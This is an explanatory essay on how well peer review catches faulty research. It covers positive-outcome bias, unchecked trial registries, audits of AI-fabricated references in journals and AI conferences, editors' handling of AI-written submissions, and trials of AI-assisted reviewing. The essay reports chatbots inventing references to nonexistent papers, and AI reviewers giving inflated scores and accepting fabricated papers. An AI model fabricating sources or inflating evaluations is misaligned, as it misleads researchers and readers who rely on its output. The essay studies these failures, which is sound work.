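Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, wrote two versions of an invented clinical trial, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between the treatments. The two versions were assessed by 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Each version contained five subtle planted errors, as Science News' *Journal bias* reported when the team presented the work.

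Reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version. That preference may be defensible, since doctors can do more with news of a treatment that works, but the other results are harder to defend. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference but only 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 compared with 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical. Apparently the reviewers liked the result and checked less carefully how the authors had obtained it.

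Reviewers' preference for positive results affects the acceptance ratio if unsound papers report positive results more often than sound ones. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless methods produce more false positives, which is a reason to expect this. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of unsound papers and 60% of sound ones are positive, and that reviewers notice no errors and accept 60% of positive papers and 40% of the others. They would accept 58% of the unsound papers and 52% of the sound ones, a ratio of 1.12, so the standard would favour unsound work.

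This would reverse if reviewers caught just over a tenth of the unsound papers they would otherwise have accepted, because the ratio would then fall below 1. The preference for positive results would still let more unsound papers through than an even-handed review, and Emerson's results suggest that the errors reviewers miss would be concentrated in the positive papers. But the experiment compared two equally flawed manuscripts, so it can't show that real reviewers favour unsound work overall.

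The size of the bias also seems to depend on who is reviewing. A later test at a 2015 conference used a similar design and found a smaller effect than most earlier studies, including one at a psychology journal in 1982. Discover magazine noted that people at the conference may have been unusually aware of the problem and more willing to judge null results fairly.

### Errors that are not on the page

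A reviewer who understands clinical trials can recognise biased randomisation from the methods section alone. Reviewers still often missed it, though they found it more often than any other error. Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors about errors concerning a study's context, which a reviewer may need outside knowledge to recognise.

Reviewers can also miss a problem when the evidence for it is all in the manuscript but spread over several pages. Baxt and colleagues (1998) gave reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, cite that figure as a reason for caution about their own survey. Of the 218 reviewers who responded, 99% said they read authors' statements about their financial interests,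 and most said they would read a paper more carefully if its lead author had ties to the drug's manufacturer. But nobody knows whether this extra care helps them find more errors.

Far more reviewers read the conflict-of-interest statement, which comes with the manuscript and takes a few seconds to read, than make a check that requires them to look somewhere else. Medical journals ask researchers to register a clinical trial before it begins and to state which outcome they will treat as the main one. Registration makes it possible to catch researchers who measure many outcomes, pick one that happened to turn out well and present it as the one they had intended to test. Nothing in the finished paper would look wrong, so a reviewer has to compare it with the trial's registry entry to discover the change.

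Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, asked reviewers whether they had looked at a trial's registry information. Of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a trial report in the previous two years, 232 said they had (34%, or 38% excluding those who gave no usable answer). Among those who hadn't, about a third said the manuscript gave no registration number, another third said they lacked time, and about a quarter thought the information would not be useful.

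Checking the trial registry would probably help reviewers find problems. A study of 323 published trials found that only 147 had been properly registered, and 46 of those (31%) reported different outcomes from the ones registered. Some such changes are legitimate, but an author should explain them. A later survey by a team that included some of the same researchers asked reviewers who had consulted the registry what they did about discrepancies. Of these reviewers, 89% said they mentioned them in their report, and 20% said they advised the editor not to accept the paper.

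Respondents disagreed about who should compare the registry entry with the paper. About 31% assigned the job to the academic editor, 26% to the managing editor and 25% to the peer reviewer. Only 7% thought reviewers should be responsible for the simpler check that the trial was registered at all. Thirteen people had not looked because they assumed the journal already had. Only 37.5% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and many respondents reviewed for leading medical journals, where people may be more aware of registration. Mathieu and colleagues think the true share of reviewers who check may be even lower.

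Looking outside the paper helps only if reviewers interpret what they find correctly. Some reviewers in the BMJ trial searched for the test papers and found that they came from published articles. A few realised that somebody had deliberately corrupted the text and looked harder for errors. Others took the earlier publication as a sign that the paper must be good.

### Who checks the references?

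Reviewers also can rarely spot a fabricated reference just by reading the text. Someone who knows the field very well might notice that a cited paper is unfamiliar, but everyone else has to search for it.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed researchers, mostly in computer science, about how they handle references. They received 94 valid responses, but only 30 people answered the questions about reviewing. Of these, 7 said they checked a submission's references carefully, 18 skimmed them and 5 did not check them at all. The study combines the last two groups in its headline figure that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. Even if these 30 people were a random sample of reviewers, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. They were not a random sample, since some answered a link on social media and others responded to emails sent to authors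 and committee members of leading conferences.

The more detailed answers suggest that even a careful check may not expose a fabrication. Twenty-eight respondents said they checked whether a reference list left out important work, but only ten said they checked whether the cited papers existed. Only 2 of the 30 reviewers frequently clicked on a link in a reference to confirm that the paper was real, and 15 did so rarely or never.

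Of the 30 reviewers, 24 (80%) had never suspected that a submission contained fake references. Few of the papers they reviewed may have had any, or reviewers who don't search for references may have little reason to become suspicious. We can't tell which from the survey. Reviewers did have reason to be wary, since 31 of the 75 respondents who used AI said that chatbots often gave them references to nonexistent papers.

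Reviewers understandably don't look up every reference. A typical paper has 30 to 50, according to Xu and colleagues. If it took three minutes to find each one and confirm that it existed, 40 references would take two hours, a little more than reviewers in the BMJ trial spent on the entire review. Checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for would take much longer.

The reviewers' priorities make sense if an incorrect reference is usually a slip, as it generally was before AI. Most of the researchers in the survey said they would mention a single incorrect citation only as a minor comment. But if they found more than about five incorrect or fake references in a submission, 56 of the 94 would reject it immediately, and the other 38 would ask the authors for an explanation. Such a paper therefore counts as unsound for most of these researchers, because knowing about the references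 would change their decision.

Of the 94, 86 said authors should make sure that references are genuine, and 3 said reviewers should. Yet 39 of the 94 admitted to copying a reference entry from the internet into their own bibliography without checking it.

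## How much faulty AI-assisted work gets past journals and conferences?

Most errors in a paper take an expert a long time to find, so nobody knows how many faulty papers journals publish. Fabricated references are easier to count because a computer can check whether millions of cited works exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical articles from peer-reviewed journals.

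### Counting papers that do not exist

A failed search doesn't prove that a cited paper is fake. The reference may be to a newspaper article, the software may have misread the title, or the databases may not cover the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched in stages. They first looked for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then picked out references to things other than academic papers, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

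Some real papers still went unmatched, but this also happened with references from before ChatGPT, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as ordinary error and attribute only the excess to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched in 2021 and 13 in 2025. They would estimate that 3 in every 1,000 references in 2025 were fabricated, without identifying which 3 of the 13 they were.

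By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so most of these references were in journal articles, which reviewers and editors had already seen.

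The evidence linking fabricated references to AI is indirect but fairly strong. Fields where authors use more AI in their writing had more of them, and so did individual papers with stronger signs of AI prose. Still, anything else that made real works harder to find after 2022 would also raise the estimate. Other errors lower it. The method misses references that attach invented authors to a real title, and it counts a non-existent paper as real if several papers on Google Scholar already cite it, which happens more often as fabricated references spread. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound.

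### A filter that works and still lets most of it through

arXiv doesn't send papers to reviewers, but its moderators, with help from automated tools, turn some away. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other problems in the same papers. Their decisions clearly worked against papers with fabricated references, yet 78.8% of those references got through.

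Most fabricated references are in accepted papers, even though rejected papers have a higher rate of them, because moderators reject so little. Suppose submitted papers contain 100,000 references, 5,600 of them in papers that moderators reject. At a rate of 2.2%, about 123 of those 5,600 are fabricated. The other 94,400 are in accepted papers, where the rate is 4.5 times lower, so about 460 are fabricated. That is 79% of all the fabricated references, close to the share that Zhao and colleagues report.

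In this example, arXiv accepts 94.5% of genuine references and about 79% of fabricated ones, an acceptance ratio of roughly 0.83. The ratio is approximate because the two published figures may not cover exactly the same period. It also counts references, while moderators decide on whole papers. But it shows how a standard can favor genuine work and still stop only about a fifth of faulty work.

Journals have more opportunity to catch these errors, since editors, reviewers and copy-editors all handle the text. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the references they counted as fabricated were still there. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it isn't the share of all submitted fabricated references that get through. It may also be too high if some of the references counted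 as fabricated were real works that the search had missed, since nobody had a reason to remove those. But even if half were real and all of those survived, journals would still have published about 71% of the fabricated references in the papers they accepted.

A journal's standing is clearly related to its rate of fabricated references only at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had a markedly lower rate and the bottom group a markedly higher one. In the eight groups between them, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

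### Why other counts differ

Topaz and colleagues audited PubMed Central for a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. Many references carry an identifier that links to a database record. The team's software compared that record with the title in the reference. If the two disagreed, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

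The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in papers from more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the difference probably comes from references that the audit could not check. As Practical Neurology notes, Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and a reference invented by AI may well not have one. They estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were truly fabricated, but they did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. Their count is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total. Even the trend may partly reflect more papers from paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, or changes in which journals the archive includes.

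Computer science conferences seem to have a bigger problem. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four leading conferences. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the work didn't exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year or venue. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, an AI conference, and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Some award-winning papers had them too.

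One of their scans cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, NeurIPS could have scanned all 21,575 submissions to its 2025 main track for about $860, although someone would still have had to check the references the software flagged. Doing the same check by hand might take a reviewer two hours per paper.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and fabricated references, had already examined 4,841 papers from the same NeurIPS conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 confirmed fabricated references in just over 50 papers, about 1.1% of those examined. Some are hard to excuse, such as references to papers by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and by "Firstname Lastname". The company has a commercial interest in finding many cases, but its published list is much shorter than the estimate by Russinovich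 and colleagues suggests. It says it found hundreds of fabricated references and published only 100, so the list is a minimum.

Smaller audits also found that the problem grew quickly in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a manual check of computing education papers, which found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Software had flagged 464 suspicious references across all the venues studied, but the researchers could confirm only 30 as fabricated.

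Counts that rely on software alone can overstate how many citations are fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier audit of 50 survey papers about language models, which had reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced to a real source. The audit's software had read the references from PDF files, where spaces go missing and identifiers run into the text next to them, so it often looked up garbled versions of real references. İlter used the papers' source files instead, checked the doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

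Zhao and colleagues avoid this mistake by subtracting the earlier error rate, provided their software garbles references about as often as it used to. Their estimate for arXiv is still nearly three times İlter's. But 11 of İlter's 13 cases came from two papers, so another sample of 50 could easily have given a different rate.

| Audit | Papers | What counts as fabricated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
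| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint repositories and PubMed Central | Titles that cannot be found, beyond the rate before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, open-access articles | References with a PubMed identifier whose title is in none of four databases | 1 in 277 papers in early 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | The work does not exist, or most of the author list is wrong | About 1 in 20 papers with at least two |
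| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | Cases that the company confirmed by hand and published | About 1 in 90 papers |
| İlter | 50 survey preprints about language models | No work matches the title and authors, after a check by hand | 13 of 9,012 references, in 4 papers |

The audits also differ on how fabricated references are distributed. İlter found them concentrated in a few papers. In the much larger samples, most affected papers had only a few fabricated references each. Of the 2,810 papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, 2,564 had one or two. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

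### What a fabricated reference says about the paper

A fabricated reference is strong evidence that nobody checked that reference, because a search would have exposed it. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the paper. In its reply to GPTZero, the NeurIPS board argued that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the citation (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

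This does happen. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the authors had a list of PubMed identifiers and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references in the published article were to papers that nobody could find. The authors may have started with a list of real papers. (The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules, so the references were not the only reason for the retraction.)

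Two months earlier, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had retracted an article whose author had used AI to find and understand the sources. Errors from that use are more serious, because there may be no real paper behind the claim. A reader who sees only the fabricated reference can't tell which kind of error produced it.

The harm a fabricated reference does also depends on how the paper uses it. An experiment may be sound even if the introduction cites a non-existent paper as background, but a review article uses the papers it cites as its evidence. Topaz and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. In one 2025 article about surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. All 18 were specific to the topic and named real urologists as authors.

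An author who didn't check the references may have skipped other checks too. There is some indirect support for this: arXiv moderators disproportionately rejected papers with fabricated references, even though they weren't looking for them, and İlter's two worst papers had many other faults in their references. But none of these audits tested whether the papers' findings were correct. To do that, someone would have to re-examine the analyses in papers with and without fabricated references, without knowing which were which.

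Whether such papers are unsound in the sense used here depends on what the people deciding would have done. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS policy treats a fabricated reference as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. If the organisers would have enforced that policy, those papers were unsound when the conference accepted them, even if every result in them is right. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former editors of leading medical journals want any published paper with a fabricated reference retracted. Topaz and colleagues would accept a correction or retraction when the fabricated references compromise the paper's conclusions. Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had not corrected 98.4% of the flagged papers by May 2026.

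A clean reference list proves even less, because an author can run a reference checker and fix whatever it flags without verifying anything else. Zhao and colleagues point out that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make is a more common error and much harder to detect.

### Do editors favour AI-written papers?

Apart from the arXiv data, these audits cover only accepted papers, so they can't give an acceptance ratio. Calculating one would also require data on the papers a journal rejected.

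*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, has released such data. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 papers the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026. The four authors are editors at the journal, so they were assessing their own and their colleagues' decisions. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to score each abstract from 0% (human) to 100% (AI-generated). In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI text in the rest of the paper too.

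The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise is the usual first step towards acceptance. The last row is calculated from the journal's figures.

| AI score of the abstract | Below 15% | 15% to 30% | 30% to 70% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
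| Sent to reviewers but with no outcome recorded | 6% of those sent | 12% | 15% | 32% |

Editors were less likely to invite revisions of papers with a lot of AI text. Those with scores above 70% made up 10% of submissions but only 3% of invitations to revise. Light use of AI did not hurt a paper's chances. Papers scoring between 15% and 30% did slightly better, but that could easily be chance.

The gap between papers with a lot of AI text and those with little is probably smaller than it looks. Nearly a third of the papers with high AI-text scores that went to reviewers had no recorded outcome, most likely because they were recent and still under review. If those papers do as well as the ones already decided, the share invited to revise will be 4.7% for scores above 70% and 12.7% for scores below 15%. Papers with a lot of AI text would then be a little over a third as likely to be invited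 to revise as papers with little, instead of about a quarter.

Part of the gap also reflects where the authors work. Editors desk-reject papers much more often when all the authors are at institutions in countries where English is not the main language. When Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference in desk-rejection rates between papers scoring 0% and 100% fell from 27 percentage points to 19. Using AI didn't improve these authors' chances of getting past the editors, although many researchers use it in the hope that better English will help.

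When the team compared papers by the same author, the AI score made no statistically significant difference to the decision. One explanation is that people who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker papers and would do so even without it. Another is that editors respond to authors' identities. The comparison may also be imprecise, because it relies only on authors who submitted papers with different amounts of AI text. The raw figures therefore don't show that AI text makes a given paper more likely to be rejected.

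They also don't show that editors can tell checked work from unchecked work, because Pangram scores only wording, and a careful study that a chatbot wrote up still gets a high score. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors usually rejected the papers on quality, without realising that AI had written them. That is plausible but untested. If editors did recognise AI prose and disliked it, the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they noticed errors.

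### Does submitting more papers pay?

At *Organization Science*, papers with scores above 70% got invitations at 27% of the rate for papers below 15%, or about 37% after allowing for those still under review. At those rates, heavy use of AI would get an author more invitations per hour of work if it cut the time per paper to less than about a third. Gartenberg and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but they write that a paper can now take days instead of weeks or months, which would be more than enough. If AI doesn't affect how well the same author's papers do, any time it saves is a gain, unless repeated rejections harm the author's reputation.

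To see whether career rewards drive the use of AI, Gartenberg and colleagues compared business schools. Many schools count publications in the 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used since 2005 to rank business schools. Schools don't announce how much they reward these publications, so the team inferred it from changes in their output. They took 48 schools whose output in those journals rose sharply after 2005 and matched each with a school that had published about as much before 2005 but did not show a similar rise.

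After ChatGPT appeared, annual submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 1.2 papers more per school at schools that had responded to the ranking than at the others. None of the extra papers had AI scores below 15%. This suggests that researchers under pressure to publish used AI to submit more papers.

But about 60% of the extra papers scored between 15% and 30%, and editors treated papers in that range as well as human-written ones. Only about one in seven scored above 70%, and the increase in papers scoring above 70% was no longer statistically significant when the team left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. So the incentive seems to have produced mainly papers with moderate amounts of AI text, which may or may not have been properly checked. The measure of incentives is also crude, because a school may have published more after 2005 by hiring more researchers rather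 than by paying them for articles in the right journals.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on arXiv, researchers whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than researchers with comparable papers, but by 2025 they were publishing about as many. Careless use of AI could have let them produce more, but they could also have been early in their careers, when researchers tend to publish more as time goes on. The comparison matched papers by date and field, so it can't separate the two explanations.

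### Why other journals may do worse

*Organization Science* has enough editors to be selective. It invited revisions of only about 10% of the papers in the table, and an editor reads every paper before any reviewer sees it. As submissions rose by 42%, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year. A journal that couldn't find 35 more volunteers would have had to spend less time on each paper or rely more on its reviewers, some of whom now use AI to write their reports.

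A selective journal also rejects most papers of every kind, so authors take them elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues checked whether papers that *Organization Science* had rejected were published in other journals. Of those with AI scores above 70%, 1.9% had been, compared with 0.8% of those below 15%. None of the high-scoring papers had appeared in a selective journal. This could mean that less selective journals accept AI-written papers more readily, but the 1.9% is only about 8 papers out of 412, and the 0.8% is about 33 out of 4,180. The article also contradicts these figures earlier in the same passage, where it states that the papers with the least AI text were the most likely to be published.

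Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references are most common in the lowest-impact journals, which is better evidence that standards vary. But those journals may check less, or they may receive more papers with fabricated references. We could tell which only by examining the papers they rejected.

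## What changes when reviewers rely on AI too?

AI saves time for reviewers as well as authors, and many reviewers now use it. The largest count comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes its reviews public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran an AI detector on every review of the papers submitted to the 2026 conference. The detector classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated and more than half as having some AI involvement.

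Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector and benefits if the problem looks large. But the detector classed none of the conference's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated, so few of the 15,899 are likely to be purely human work. The distinction between a generated review and a heavily edited one is less certain. If a reviewer gives a chatbot detailed notes and asks for a finished report, the result could be classed as either.

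ICLR reports in its retrospective that it ran two AI-text detectors on all 76,139 reviews. If both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews. They didn't penalise reviewers for a flag alone, because detectors make mistakes and some reviewers use AI only to tidy up their own sound judgements. Area chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of a poor review, much as they would treat a review's being very short.

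Reviewers in other fields use AI too. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports more AI text over time in a sample of reviews from ICLR and *Nature Communications*. At *Organization Science*, the management journal whose editors analysed their own submissions, more than 30% of reviews now show some AI use.

### More about theory, less about data

Gartenberg and colleagues counted words related to theory, data and other topics in reviews, adjusting for differences between papers and between reviewers' usual habits. Reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data. They were about as long as human reviews but much harder to read, and mostly AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of topics.

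Word counts are a crude measure, but the shift is unhelpful because many of the errors that make a paper unsound are in its data and methods.

AI reviewers also repeat themselves from paper to paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" when reviewing 22% of them, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. A question that could be asked about any paper doesn't show that the reviewer examined this one. Among real ICLR reviews, the AI-written ones were also more alike than the rest, but the difference was much smaller.

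At *Organization Science*, AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. But the estimate is imprecise, and fully AI-written reviews could have lowered the rejection rate by up to about 9 percentage points or raised it by up to 15. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgement or the other reviewers.

If one of three reviewers reports no errors, the journal has in effect lost a reviewer, even if the editor ignores the report. At the detection rate in the BMJ trial, the chance that anyone notices a given major error falls from 64% to 49%.

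### Do AI-assisted reviews let more papers in?

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined whether AI-assisted reviews affected decisions at ICLR 2024. They ran an AI-text detector on all 28,028 reviews and subtracted its false alarm rate on reviews from earlier years. At least 15.8% of the reviews had AI help, and almost half of the papers received at least one such review.

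On a scale from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews gave scores averaging 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

To see whether this affected acceptance, they paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. The two papers had the same number of reviews and identical scores except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the advantage was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

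This doesn't prove that AI raised the scores, because lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use it. The study also didn't measure whether the papers were sound. If AI-assisted reviews help sound and unsound papers equally, they weaken the standard without favouring unsound work. At the hypothetical journal that accepts 30% of sound papers and 15% of unsound ones, adding 3.1 percentage points to both rates would raise the ratio of the unsound rate to the sound rate from 0.5 to 0.55.

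The best randomised evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had two policies on AI use by reviewers. One banned it. The other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical.

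Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed some AI, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed half of that difference. In an earlier experiment, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text, so length seems to serve as a superficial sign of quality in reviews as well as in papers.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the trial harder to interpret. In a sample checked with Pangram, 59% of the reviews of papers moved to the AI ban looked fully human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the looser rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rules admitted using it in ways those rules prohibited. The conference's enforcement system flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

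The trial therefore compared more AI use with less. With about 3.8 reviews per paper, a paper under the looser rules had roughly 0.8 more reviews with AI text than one under the ban. If each of those extra reviews had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as at ICLR 2024, the acceptance rate under the looser rules should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

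This rough calculation suggests that the extra AI use at ICML didn't produce the same boost, probably because most of it was permitted. Reviewers most often reported using AI to polish text and understand the paper. The trial can't show what happens when a reviewer lets AI choose the score. Emi found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI involvement still gave higher scores, but didn't compare reviews of the same paper.

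### Feedback on a reviewer's draft

AI can also comment on a review that a person has already written. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025 on about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews, selected at random. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, an AI system checked it for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It suggested changes, which the reviewer could ignore. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on a particular model. The AI pointed out that the results were in a table, and the reviewer replaced the question with a more specific one.

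Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They looked only at reviews whose authors had followed most of the advice, so the average benefit was smaller. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant.

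The designers kept the system from suggesting new criticisms, so the trial provides good evidence that AI can help reviewers explain their objections, but no evidence that it helps them notice errors. Reviewers may not want that kind of help. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed people who had received the suggestions, and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted anything that challenged their judgement of the paper.

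### Errors that human reviewers missed

The case for letting AI look for errors itself is stronger than these trials suggest. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or run short of time, and it can go through every table, reference and file of code. In one experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only 1 of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference mentioned a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4, now a very old model, could identify some of the flaws.

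Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

The human reviewers in the BMJ trial reported about 29% of the major errors, but those were different errors in different papers, and the figure may understate what they noticed. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have caught nearly all the errors but been useless to an editor.

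For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the reviewer. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned.

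One AI reviewer read the code behind a paper on simulating molecules. It reported that a central calculation didn't guard against a situation that becomes more likely the longer a simulation runs, and that recreating this situation crashed the code. A human reviewer of the same paper asked for a comparison with another common method. Both comments could be useful, but few volunteer reviewers would have run the code.

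The comparison probably makes AI reviewers look somewhat better than they are. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average, and a longer list is likely to include more minor points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often didn't know what was normal in a particular subfield, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated small problems as serious. Since all 82 papers were eventually published, the study can't show whether AI reviewers would have kept unsound papers out.

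AI reviews are already practical on a large scale. The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, produced one for each of its 22,977 main-track submissions in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to an optional survey preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

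AI reviewers' scores seem less useful than their comments. In the test on 60 ICLR papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found in other tests that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates, often after raising integrity concerns that an editor who looked only at the scores would have missed.

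Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both kinds of review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against AI scores than it seems, because area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have discounted them. Most papers also probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy. Some of the final decisions may also have been wrong.

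### When the referee shares the authors' mistake

The risks change if AI writes some of the papers and also decides which ones to publish. Suppose 100 papers answer the same yes-or-no question. Twenty of them simply repeat an AI's answer. The other 80 are careful, independent work, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, about 64 papers give the right answer and 36 give the wrong one (the 20 that repeat the AI's answer and 16 careful ones). A reader who goes with the majority will be right.

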